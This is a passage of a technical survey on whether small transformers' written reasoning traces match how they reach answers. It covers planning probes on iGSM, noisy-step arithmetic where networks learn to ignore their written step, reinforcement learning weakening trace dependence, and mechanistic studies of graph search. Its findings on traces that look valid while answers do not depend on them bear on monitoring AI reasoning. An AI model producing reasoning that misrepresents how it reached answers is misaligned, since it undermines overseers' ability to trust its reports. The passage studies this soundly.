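### Solutions with nothing superfluous

Readers of a trace can be as tempted to interpret missing steps as extra ones. Many iGSM problems state quantities that the question does not need, and the standard training traces leave these out. Ye, Xu and colleagues found that their network left them out too, even on problems with more operations than any in training. They saw this as evidence that the network plans its solution before writing it.

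Suppose, for example, that a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. After computing X, a network could compute either E or Y next. If it consistently chooses Y, it must have some way to tell that the question doesn't need E. A network that couldn't tell this could still reach the answer by computing everything, but its solutions would be longer.

Ye, Xu and colleagues also looked for the plan inside the network. After the network had read the problem and the question, but before it wrote anything, they appended the name of one quantity and used a probe to predict from the last layer's activity whether the question needed that quantity. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed, apart from a small trainable change to its input layer. The same method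 worked less well on a network with random weights, so at least most of the information came from what the network had learned.

Another probe tested whether, before the question appeared, the network's internal states already encoded which quantities depended on which others. The probe was more than 99% accurate, even for quantities that the question did not need. The training traces never computed those quantities, so the network had learned more than the traces required.

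### Training on padded solutions

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the network learned only from minimal traces, which contain no unneeded quantities, so it may leave out such quantities simply because those traces did. To test this, they trained one network only on padded traces, which compute every quantity in the problem, and another on 90% padded traces and 10% minimal ones.

The last row of the table describes a hypothetical network that always computes every quantity. Some of its traces would still be minimal, because some problems contain no unneeded quantities.

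| Training traces | Unneeded quantities per trace, 15 operations | Minimal traces, 15 operations (%) | Unneeded quantities per trace, 23 operations | Minimal traces, 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minimal | 0.00 | 99.9 | 0.13 | 93.8 |
| 90% padded | 1.20 | 73.9 | 0.77 | 77.7 |
| All padded | 2.45 | 40.2 | 1.35 | 60.9 |
| (Everything computed) | 2.66 | 37.8 | 1.35 | 60.0 |

The network trained only on padded traces included nearly every unneeded quantity. About 40% of its traces at 15 operations were minimal, but almost all of these came from problems with no unneeded quantities. Whether a network writes minimal solutions therefore depends strongly on its training traces.

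At 15 operations, 74% of the traces from the network trained on the mixture were minimal. About 44% would have been if it had padded them as often as its training data did. One likely reason for the difference is that the network always wrote the most probable next token. A needed quantity can come next in both kinds of training trace, while an unneeded one can come next only in a padded trace, so the needed quantity is slightly more probable. This explanation requires that the network can distinguish needed quantities from unneeded ones.

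On problems with 23 operations, two networks trained only on padded traces answered 68.7% and 67.0% correctly, while three trained on minimal traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. On problems with 15 operations, training on padded traces gave lower accuracy. The advantage on the longer problems may come from practice with longer traces, because a padded solution to a familiar problem can contain as many steps as a minimal solution to a harder one.

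These results make minimal solutions weaker evidence of planning, but they don't rule out planning. A network trained on minimal traces still has to produce minimal solutions to problems it has never seen, and copying the general style of its training data is not enough to determine which quantities to omit.

### Asking the same problem a new question

A network could have learned which quantities to omit without attending much to the question. Puduppully and colleagues note that every training problem asks for the last quantity in the main chain of calculations, and no other quantity depends on it. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs in a salt marsh. A network could leave out the walruses because they are not part of that chain, rather than by working out what the question requires. Both methods give the same trace on the standard test problems.

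The researchers first added more irrelevant sentences but kept the question about the end of the chain. The new problems typically contained 6 to 11 sentences that the question didn't need, and about a third of these described quantities that depended on the chain. The network still ignored nearly all of them. On problems with 20 operations, only 1.3% of its correct answers came with a trace that contained unneeded steps.

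They then kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. If the new question is how many salivary glands each manatee has, the total number of organs is no longer needed. The table shows how often the network's correct answers came with a padded trace, on problems that had 20 operations before the question changed.

| Problem text | Original question (%) | New question (%) |
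|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| With more irrelevant sentences | 1.3 | 9.6 |

Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the network computed came from the solution to the original question, although that solution contained only 18% to 28% of the unneeded quantities available. In one problem about bird parks, the original question was how many bones a mahi-mahi has, and the new one was how many animals an aviary has. The network answered the new question correctly, but along the way it computed four quantities needed only for the original question, including the number of bones in a dolphin lagoon. Every step was legal, so the trace passed the checker.

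Puduppully and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that minimality in iGSM is a property of how the questions are posed. More than 90% of the correct answers to new questions still had minimal traces, even in problems with many irrelevant sentences. A network that did not use the new question until it happened to reach the right quantity would presumably have included unnecessary steps in many more traces. The network seems to use the question in most cases, but sometimes to follow a pattern that worked throughout its training.

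Ye, Xu and colleagues had run the re-asking test and obtained similar results, with an average of 0.12 unneeded quantities per correct solution on problems that originally had 20 operations. Puduppully and colleagues found 0.18. The two teams disagree mainly about what these cases mean. Ye, Xu and colleagues treat them as occasional errors in an otherwise sound plan, while Puduppully and colleagues treat them as signs that the network never had to plan for the question.

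The probes offer some support to both sides. On re-asked problems, the probe for needed quantities was still right 93% to 96% of the time, so the network does not just store a fixed list for the original question. But when the network wrote an unneeded quantity, the probe had already classified it as needed 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the length of the problem. The habit therefore seems to affect the network's internal activity before the first step, not only its choice of words as it writes.

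Minimal traces alone are therefore poor evidence of planning. Together, the probes and the re-asking test support the narrower claim that, before it writes anything, the network has usually identified most of the quantities it will need, with a bias towards those that its training questions would have required. The shared mistakes suggest that the network uses this information to choose its steps, but the probes do not establish this, and confirming it would require intervening on the network's internal activity.

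If the network does plan this way, a minimal trace would contain the calculation but leave out how the network selected its steps, much as the backward searcher's trace left out the search from the goal. Ye, Xu and colleagues observe that people usually work backwards from the question on paper to find out what they need, while the network does this without writing it down.

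## How the link between trace and answer changes during training

Most of the experiments so far tested networks only after training. Two studies followed small transformers through training and found opposite trends. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found that networks gave right answers after wrong traces early in training, and that traces and answers came to match later. Wang and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular arithmetic used the written step at first but ignored it by the end.

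### Questions about remembered facts

Pengmei and colleagues trained twelve-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as a person's height. The training data included every individual fact, but it included multi-step questions about only 900 of the entities. They then tested the networks on multi-step questions about the other 100, which required combining facts that had appeared only individually in training.

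There were four tasks:

- Comparison: which of several entities has the highest or lowest value? The trace lists the values.
- Sorting: what is the order of several entities by value? The trace lists each entity with its value.
- Intersection: which entity meets all of several conditions? The trace lists the entities that meet each one.
- Composition: which entity does a series of relations lead to? The trace names each entity on the way.

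Composition is a walk along the labelled edges of a graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relations. For example, "Alice, works at, headquarters in" leads from Alice to her company and then to a city. Unlike a maze prompt, the question doesn't include the edges, so the network has to recall them from training. The network also doesn't have to search, because each label specifies which edge to take.

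### Right answers before right traces

Pengmei and colleagues measured the percentage of outputs in which the answer was right but the trace was not entirely right. On comparison and sorting, this percentage was near zero at first, when the network got almost nothing right. It rose as the network began to give right answers after traces that skipped or contradicted steps, then fell back to near zero as the traces also became correct. Pengmei and colleagues call this a transient phase of unfaithfulness, and suggest that the network finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the written procedure.

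They plot the gap but don't say how many training steps it lasts, though their fitted learning curves give a rough idea. For networks trained with traces, accuracy on comparison reached half its eventual level after 11,000 to 20,000 steps. Accuracy on sorting took 55,000 to 200,000 steps to reach half its eventual level, and training ended at 200,000. With more entities in each question, the gap grew larger and took longer to close.

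The gap measures trace validity among correct answers, which is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the word "unfaithfulness" suggests. A network that guesses among three entities will be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. Guessing can't fully explain the gap, though, because the gap grew with more entities, where guesses succeed less often. A wrong trace can also lead to the right answer. If three heights are 65, 72 and 68, writing 66 for the first doesn't change who is tallest. In sorting, the answer score gives credit for each entity in the right place, while the combined score requires everything to be right, so a perfect trace followed by a partly correct order also widens the gap.

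Pengmei and colleagues do not report such a phase for composition, the only task that is a walk through a graph. On this task, the network trained with traces generalised to the unfamiliar entities within 3,000 steps.

### When right steps don't lead to right answers

The table shows the percentage correct on unfamiliar entities at the end of training, for the smallest version of each task. The last column is for networks trained with traces.

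| Task | Answers, no trace | Answers, with trace | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 3 entities | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 18 | 92 | 99 |
| Composition, 2 relations | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 0 | 1 | 93 |

On comparison, the trace mainly made learning faster. Without one, accuracy took 62,000 to 192,000 steps to reach half its eventual level.

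On composition, the network failed completely without the trace and succeeded completely with it, even though the trace for two relations is a single token naming the intermediate entity. After writing that token, the network only has to recall one more fact, a step it practised in training. Without the token, it has to combine two facts in one forward pass, which it has never done for these entities. The answer very probably depends on the written entity, and replacing that entity with another would test this directly.

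Intersection shows that valid steps don't guarantee a correct answer. The 93% comes from a trace format in which the network lists the entities that meet each condition, counts the overlap, and then answers. When Pengmei and colleagues removed the counting step, the network got 100% of the intermediate steps right but only 1% of the answers, even though the answer was the name that appeared in both lists. With three conditions, it got 84% of the steps right but only 7% of the answers, even with the counting step. Putting the count before the lists reduced step accuracy to 2 or 3%, presumably because the network then had to give the result of the comparison before listing the entities.

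The network may not have been using its lists on these questions. With 1,000 entities and about 50 possible values, each list should contain roughly 20 names, so picking one at random would give the right answer about 5% of the time. The network may have learned to favour familiar names, because the answer to every intersection question in training was one of the 900 familiar entities. In the test, the answer was always one of the other 100, so a network with this bias would almost always pick a wrong name. The bias would not affect comparison questions, because all the entities in a test question of that type are unfamiliar. Pengmei and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the task and do not test this alternative.

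### What causal tracing showed

Pengmei and colleagues also used causal tracing, which intervenes on a network's internal activity. They ran a network on a question, then again with one token of the question replaced. They copied the activity at one position and layer from the second run into the first and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. A large drop means the answer depended on the activity at that position and layer.

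For comparison and sorting, the important activity was in layers 1 to 7 without a trace, but no position or layer stood out with one. Composition with a trace showed a strong pattern in the middle and upper layers, which Pengmei and colleagues describe as serial. They did not run this analysis on composition without a trace, because the network couldn't do the task, and they don't report it for intersection.

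The composition result is consistent with a network that looks up one fact after another, as its trace describes. The results for comparison and sorting are harder to interpret. The network may spread the calculation over several positions, so that changing one has little effect. The method also starts by changing the question rather than the trace, so we can't infer from the lack of a clear pattern whether the answer depends on the values written in the trace.

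### Arithmetic with unreliable steps

Wang and colleagues test that dependence by changing the written step. Their task is arithmetic and involves no search, but it is relevant to graph tasks because the network can get its answer from either the prompt or the written step. A network solving a maze can also use either source, since the prompt contains the whole maze. The arithmetic task has only one written step, which makes it much easier to tell which source the network uses.

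The researchers introduced random errors, or noise, into the 2 million training examples. They replaced either a number in the prompt or the first number in the written step, but always kept the answer to the original problem:

| Example | Prompt | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 × 9 − 19 | 18 − 19 | 96 |
| Noise in the step | 2 × 9 − 19 | 54 − 19 | 96 |
| Noise in the prompt | 2 × 41 − 19 | 18 − 19 | 96 |

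If 10% of the steps and 1% of the prompts contain errors, a network that calculates from the step will match the training answer about 90% of the time, while one that calculates from the prompt will match it about 99% of the time. Training therefore rewards the network for ignoring the step.

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways. Under the first definition, the reasoning is faithful if the written step and the answer are both right for every prompt, which combines what this report calls trace validity and answer correctness. The second, stricter definition requires the network to write the right step and reason stepwise, meaning that it calculates its answer from that step alone. If the network instead calculates its answer from the prompt alone, they call this skip-step reasoning. Neither definition covers how the network worked out the step.

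### The noise threshold

On error-free training data, reasoning stepwise and reasoning directly from the prompt both always give the right answer, but the networks learned to reason stepwise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since calculating the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the prompt. To check whether the order of the text was responsible, they put the simpler expression first and the longer one second. The network still calculated its answer from the simpler expression, although this meant skipping the one just before the answer.

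They then trained networks with different amounts of noise and tested each one by replacing the number in its written step with a random one. When the steps contained little noise, the replacement almost always changed the answer. Once noise in the steps passed a critical threshold, the share of answers that stayed the same rose sharply. This threshold depended on the noise level in the prompts and was generally higher than that level, so networks kept using the written step even when the prompt was slightly more reliable.

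With harder prompts of the form (a + b) × c − d, which require three operations, networks tolerated more noise in the steps before they began to skip them. This experiment also reduced the modulus from 97 to 29. If difficulty has the same effect in graph tasks, networks should be less likely to skip the trace when the path is hard to find directly. If the graph were too large to solve in one forward pass, they could not skip the trace at all.

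### From using the step to skipping it

With 10% noise in the reasoning steps and 1% in the prompts, a single network changed its method during training. It learned the format within the first 1,000 training steps, then reasoned step by step with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed flat while the network was in a mixed mode, then rose to about 99% because it began to skip the reasoning step.

In the mixed mode, the network used both the prompt and the written step. If they led to the same result, it gave that result. If they led to different results, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification, because the network can respond this way only if it has compared the two results.

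Two findings support this interpretation. The network's predictions became less certain in this phase, even though its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, kept falling. At about the same time, its internal activity began to differ more between consistent and inconsistent examples, and this difference shrank once the network skipped the step. This is good evidence that the network detected contradictions, but the researchers did not alter that activity to confirm that it caused the uncertainty, and the written trace contained no sign of doubt.

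The network also made poor use of what it detected. When the noise was 10% in both places, the network stayed in the mixed mode until training ended. If the prompt and the step disagree at this noise level, each has about a 47% chance of leading to the right answer, so a network that used this information well would split nearly all its probability between the two results instead of spreading it over 97 results. Wang and colleagues suggest that training had become stuck.

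The mixed mode was easier to see in some networks than in others. A five-layer network passed through the early phases so quickly that its uncertainty never visibly rose, but a rise did appear when the researchers increased the modulus to 113. The timing of the phases, and even which phase came last, also varied between training sets generated in the same way.

Wang and colleagues use another experiment to argue that shortcuts encourage skipping. They used problems such as (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and looked separately at those where c was 0, 2 or 19, because the answer is then more likely to be 0. Changing the step affected the answer less on these problems. This is weak evidence of skipping, because even a perfect stepwise reasoner would change its answer less often. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and when c is 19, the answer depends only on whether a − b is odd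 or even.

### Why longer training had opposite effects

With longer training, traces and answers matched better in Pengmei and colleagues' study, but in the noisy arithmetic study the answer stopped depending on the trace. The difference is most likely due to the quality of the training traces. Pengmei and colleagues used traces that were always right, so a network never gained accuracy by ignoring them. In the noisy arithmetic study, the prompt was often more reliable than the trace, and with more training the network learned to use the prompt instead.

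The studies also measured different things, and the same network could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Even with 10% noise, the right step is by far the most likely one for any prompt, so a skip-step network that always writes its most likely token will write the right step and then the right answer. The gap that Pengmei and colleagues measured would be zero, although changing the step would not change the answer. When their gap closes, traces have become valid, but the answers may not depend on them.

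A third study, which used a graph task with noise-free data, found a similar loss of dependence. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, used reachability questions in which only one of two candidate nodes could be reached. They changed one edge in the prompt so that the other candidate became the right answer, and confirmed the new answer with a breadth-first search. A small GPT-2 model trained to write its steps switched to the new answer in 72.5% of the cases it had originally answered correctly.

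Jin and colleagues also trained a model whose written steps they gradually replaced with internal vectors that no one can read. Over ten passes through the training data, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that switched after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When they postponed the main replacement by six passes, the drop came six passes later, so the additional training alone did not cause it. These edits changed the graph and left the trace alone, so they tested whether the answer followed the edges. A separate test replaced the vectors with random noise, which changed 13.9% of answers early in training and none by the end, so the model had come to rely less on these steps as it became more accurate.

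### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Pengmei and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, trained their networks to predict traces that the researchers supplied. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for reaching the right answer through traces it writes itself. Neither study used it, so they can't show whether it would close the gap or whether it would make a model skip its steps. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning made traces less valid in one network but not in another.

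In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answer causally depends on its trace. They cut traces off at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. After reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model depended less on its trace in 19 of them. Where traces after training were both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to use, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

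On eight of these puzzles, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 traces, its dependence score reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without them. This fits the view that good training traces help preserve the link between trace and answer.

Two studies of pretrained models found little change from post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave models traces written at different stages and found no reliable evidence that later post-training changed how strongly the models responded to a trace's source. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found that reliance on written steps differed by no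 more than 0.03 in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a network to use its trace when it has no other way to solve the problem. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a graph of two separate chains, in which the network has to name the last node of the chain that contains the start node. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, rewarded only for its final answer, learns to write out the nodes in order, even though moving back and forth along the right chain would also earn a high reward. They also prove that the network learns almost nothing, even after a very long time, unless training includes enough easy examples, in which the start node is near the end of the chain.

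## Looking inside networks trained on graph tasks

Several groups have examined the internal activity of small transformers that find paths, and they describe four ways the models choose the next node. None of these is a textbook search that runs in the same order as the written path.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe can show that a network holds information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching, which includes the causal tracing that Pengmei and colleagues used, tests whether the network uses the information by copying activity from one run into another. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it starts from a hypothesis about what the activity means. If some activity stands for "the node two edges above the goal", replacing it with activity from any other problem with the same node in that position should not change the output.

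In circuit reconstruction, researchers make many small changes to find which operations matter for an answer and what information each one depends on. They then join these operations into a circuit that leads from the prompt to the output.

### A path written forwards but found backwards

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters that finds paths in random binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no outgoing edges. The network writes only the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

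The five-edge graph from S to G, a small tree (S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D, D→G), illustrates the method. In the first layer, the network combines the two ends of each edge, so the position of D in B→D holds both B and D. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where it will produce the next token. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node just reached and copies the node at the start of that edge.

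| Layer | Edge found | Nodes held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | G |
| 2 | D→G | G, D |
| 3 | B→D | G, D, B |
| 4 | S→B | G, D, B, S |

The chain has now reached S, the start of the path, from B, so the network writes B. To choose the next node, it starts from G again, climbs to D and then B, and writes D. The finished path reads S, B, D, G, although the network chose each node by working back from G.

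Brinkmann and colleagues support this account with probes and interventions. After the first layer, a probe could read the complete edge from the position of its end node with a perfect score of 1.00, but it scored only 0.19 from the position of the start node. They then used causal scrubbing on the later layers. In the small tree, this would mean replacing the output of layer 3 with its output on another tree in which B is also two edges above the goal. For paths of up to five edges, the network performed nearly as well after such replacements. The network's method is limited to five edges because it uses one of the six layers to combine the edges.

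For longer paths, the network runs the same climb from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions in the prompt whose content it no longer needs, then joins a piece to the chain from the goal. Many of these positions come before the goal in the text, so the network must build those pieces without information about the goal, and it never uses some of them. Patching these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The last two layers also favour nodes that can be reached from the current one and are not leaves, which helps the network guess when it cannot find the whole route.

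This network is a real example of the backward searcher, except that it writes a path instead of a search. The path is correct, but anyone who read it as a record of the network's reasoning would get the order wrong. The network still uses the nodes it has written to track its position and so determine where to stop as it works back from the goal.

The analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. It is also limited to a network with one attention head per layer, which makes the network easier to analyze.

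### Sets of reachable nodes that grow in parallel

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a more parallel method in networks that work on directed graphs without cycles. The network receives a graph of up to 41 nodes, a start and a goal, and outputs only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It has six layers, each of which computes with vectors of only 16 numbers. Every position can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a position can attend only to earlier ones.

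For each node, the network stores the set of reachable nodes found so far, and each layer merges sets that overlap. In the small tree, one round of merging gives B the set {B, D} and D the set {D, G}. A second round gives B the set {B, D, G}. B is the right choice from S because its set contains G, while A's set contains only A and C. The search range can double with each layer, compared with tripling in Ye and colleagues' idealised networks.

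Saparov and colleagues found this method by changing individual attention weights and noting which changes lowered the score of the network's answer. They then altered nodes and positions in the prompt to learn what information each important operation depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information to the final output from every node on the path. At every search length, this held for 92% to 99% of examples in a network trained on a balanced mix of short and long searches, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

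However, finding these merges does not show that the network used them to produce its answer. Another network was trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually only a step or two away. The table compares the two networks by the number of lookahead steps required.

| Steps ahead | Random graphs: correct (%) | Random graphs: explained (%) | Balanced graphs: correct (%) | Balanced graphs: explained (%) |
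|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| 5 | 26 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| 6 | 28 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| 8 | 31 | 79 | 100 | 96 |

At five steps, the network trained on random graphs was usually wrong, yet the method still found the merges in 88% of examples. So in most of those examples, a circuit must have linked the nodes of the correct path even though the network output the wrong node. Saparov and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may use other methods alongside the merges.

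Larger graphs were harder to learn. With eight-layer networks, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum graph size rose to 50 nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60 million did not consistently change how much training the network needed.

Saparov and colleagues then tested whether writing out the search would remove the difficulty. They trained networks to predict the next node in a depth-first search, given the graph and the nodes visited so far. Networks with only three layers learned this at every size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total. A second format, in which the network first picks a visited node with an unexplored edge and then follows that edge, also became harder on larger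 graphs.

The study concludes that written search does not solve the problem. That is a fair conclusion about the resources training requires, but it doesn't establish a limit on what written search can do. Amiri and colleagues' networks learned to write out a breadth-first search almost perfectly on graphs of up to 35 nodes.

### Choosing the next node by distance

A network that can identify which nodes are close to the goal may not need to search. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on paths through a single fixed graph. The prompt gives a goal and a start but no edges, so the network has to learn the graph during training. It writes a path and then labels the two nodes as connected or not. Networks that wrote the path did this better than networks that answered directly, especially when the training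 paths were shorter than the test paths.

For the internal analysis, Khona and colleagues reduced the network to a single attention layer. This layer paid attention almost only to the goal and the current node, which suggested a simple rule:

$$\text{next node} = \arg\max_x \; e_x \cdot (v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{current}})$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector the network has learned for node $x$, and the two $v$ terms are vectors that the attention layer computes from the goal and the current node. The rule picks the node whose vector best matches the sum of the two $v$ terms. A node's match with $v_{\text{goal}}$ weakens as its distance to the goal grows, so the network favours nodes near the goal. The other term presumably favours nodes that the current node has an edge to.

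On 500 new pairs of nodes, the rule found a correct path 99.8% of the time and the network 99.6%. Any good path-finding method would score close to 100%, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the two work the same way. Stronger evidence is that they produced exactly the same path for more than 75% of 2,000 pairs, although the graph offers many routes. The rule uses the network's own learned vectors, so it is a simplified version of the network rather than a separate program.

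Such a network chooses each node based on the goal and the last node written, so it has no plan in the usual sense, and later steps depend heavily on earlier ones. The path accurately records the nodes the network chose, but it does not show the comparison of distances behind each choice.

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for graphs that change with every prompt. They trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The test graphs were new, so the transformers had to work out distances from the list of edges in the prompt.

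Their proposed algorithm, spectral line navigation, gives each edge a set of coordinates. It first builds the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if the original edges share an endpoint. It then takes each edge's coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the line graph. These coordinates tend to place nearby edges close together. At each step, the algorithm compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, and follows the one closest to any of the goal's edges.

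Three findings suggest that the network uses this algorithm. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal. The distances between the network's internal vectors for edges correlate strongly with the spectral distances (0.92 in a network with four heads). Written as an ordinary program, the algorithm finds the shortest path 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the network.

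This is weaker evidence than Khona and colleagues offer. The program does not use the network's weights, and Cohen and colleagues do not report how often it takes the same route as the network. The program also needs more eigenvectors for some graphs than for others. One was enough for about 80% of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues report how many the rest needed before the program succeeded. If the 99.32% counts a graph as solved whenever some number of eigenvectors works, the program had an advantage over the network.

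Cohen and colleagues predicted that the network's internal vectors would need at least 45 numbers, because a ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges. In their tests, networks with vectors of 64 numbers learned the task, and those with 32 did not. With 32, a network could still learn graphs of up to 25 edges, but not graphs of up to 35. This fits the proposal, though a narrower network might fail for other reasons. Altering the edge vectors to see whether the path changes would be a more direct test, but the study doesn't do this.

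### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that a network can also learn to write paths without learning to find them. It uses path-star graphs, which have a start node in the centre and several separate arms of equal length. The network has to write the path from the start node to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has just one edge leading on. That choice is easy to make by starting at the goal and following the only route back.

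The problem comes from the usual way of training on text, in which the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it has to predict the third node of a path, the second is already in the input, so it can look up the edge that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, only predicting the first node can still train it to search.

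That single node provides little training signal. To trace an arm of four edges back from the goal, the network needs four correct lookups in a row, and getting only three right doesn't improve its guess. With $c$ possible lookup rules at each of $l$ steps, it may have to try something like $c^l$ combinations.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which meant they were right about one time in five on graphs with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks almost always followed that node's arm to its end, even if the goal was on another. But when the training paths ran from the goal to the start, even small networks trained from scratch solved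 the task.

The reversed path is a written version of the search that Brinkmann and colleagues found inside their network. That network also learned from forward paths, with the correct earlier nodes in its input, so the cheat doesn't always prevent a network from learning to search. A likely reason for the difference is that a random tree has forks at many depths. Some choices in Brinkmann and colleagues' data were only one or two edges from the goal, and a network could learn those first and then extend the same method to choices farther from the goal.

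Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives this kind of explanation for why other researchers' networks could learn to search. In his own experiments with eight-layer transformers, the standard task was unlearnable even on graphs of nine nodes. It became learnable on small graphs after any of several changes:

- hiding some of the earlier path nodes during training
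- training the network to rank all the upcoming nodes, not just predict the next one
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs
- varying the length of the arms or the position of the goal

Frydenlund argues that each change lets the network practise shorter versions of the same lookup. None of the changes worked well as the arms became longer or more numerous. The outcome also depended on details of training. When the goal could be any node on an arm, networks that saw new graphs throughout training often learned the task on small graphs, but in a setting close to the original, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

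In another experiment, Frydenlund trained networks to start by writing a trace that pairs the first node of each arm with its last. The networks learned which nodes were first and which were last, but they almost never learned to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. He concludes that the hard part is following an arm from one end to the other, not planning. The two are little different here, since the only planning the task requires is following an arm back from the goal.

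In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat by asking only for the first node. They trained each network on arms of a single length, with no shorter examples to learn from. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to choose between arms of three nodes but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. The cheat therefore cannot be the only obstacle. Fine-tuning GPT-4o, a much larger model, raised the limit only to five, the longest length at which it did detectably better than chance. When trained to write out the backward steps, pretrained models solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

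Other researchers changed the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network that also predicted the order of later tokens reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five. Networks that separately predicted each of several upcoming tokens failed on the same graphs. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained to predict their own next internal state solved nearly every problem on all the path-star graphs tested.

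Diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right, can also solve the five-arm graphs almost perfectly. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that some training runs succeeded while others never improved, and that the learning signal was reliable only when the model filled in the path backwards from the goal.

Networks can also learn the task when the graph is stored in their weights. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks on the edges of one very large path-star graph and on the paths to some of its goals. The networks could then produce the paths to other goals. As in Khona and colleagues' work, the networks' internal vectors for the nodes reflected distances across the graph, including distances between nodes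 that never appeared together in training. This reduced a choice that would otherwise need many lookups to a single comparison.

### Continuous thought and the search that may not be there

Some models work through intermediate steps without writing them as words. In continuous thought, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing an answer. A written step usually names one node, but a vector could in principle represent several. Hao and colleagues argued that their continuous-thought model, Coconut, holds many branches of a search at once and explores them breadth-first.

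As evidence, they stopped the model after each thought and measured how likely it was to name each candidate node. In the small tree from S to G, this would mean comparing A with B after the first thought, and C with D after the second. The probability was spread over several nodes at first and then concentrated on those that led to the goal. A breadth-first search that gradually discards bad branches might look like this.

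In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether feeding the vectors back causes this pattern. They trained versions of GPT-2 on a task that states the edges of a graph as sentences. One control model had the same training stages as Coconut, but its thoughts were fixed, learned tokens, so no thought could pass its result to the next through the input. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages.

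| Model | Feeds vectors back | Breadth-first pattern | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Yes | Yes | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Fixed thought tokens | No | Yes | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | Yes | Reversed | 96.0 | 91.8 |

The pattern seems to come from the order of training, because it appeared without the feedback that was supposed to produce it and reversed when the feedback stayed but the training stages changed. Aswal and colleagues also found that most of the probability was on nodes leading to the right answer. If the model were tracking several branches at once, wrong branches should have had a substantial share too.

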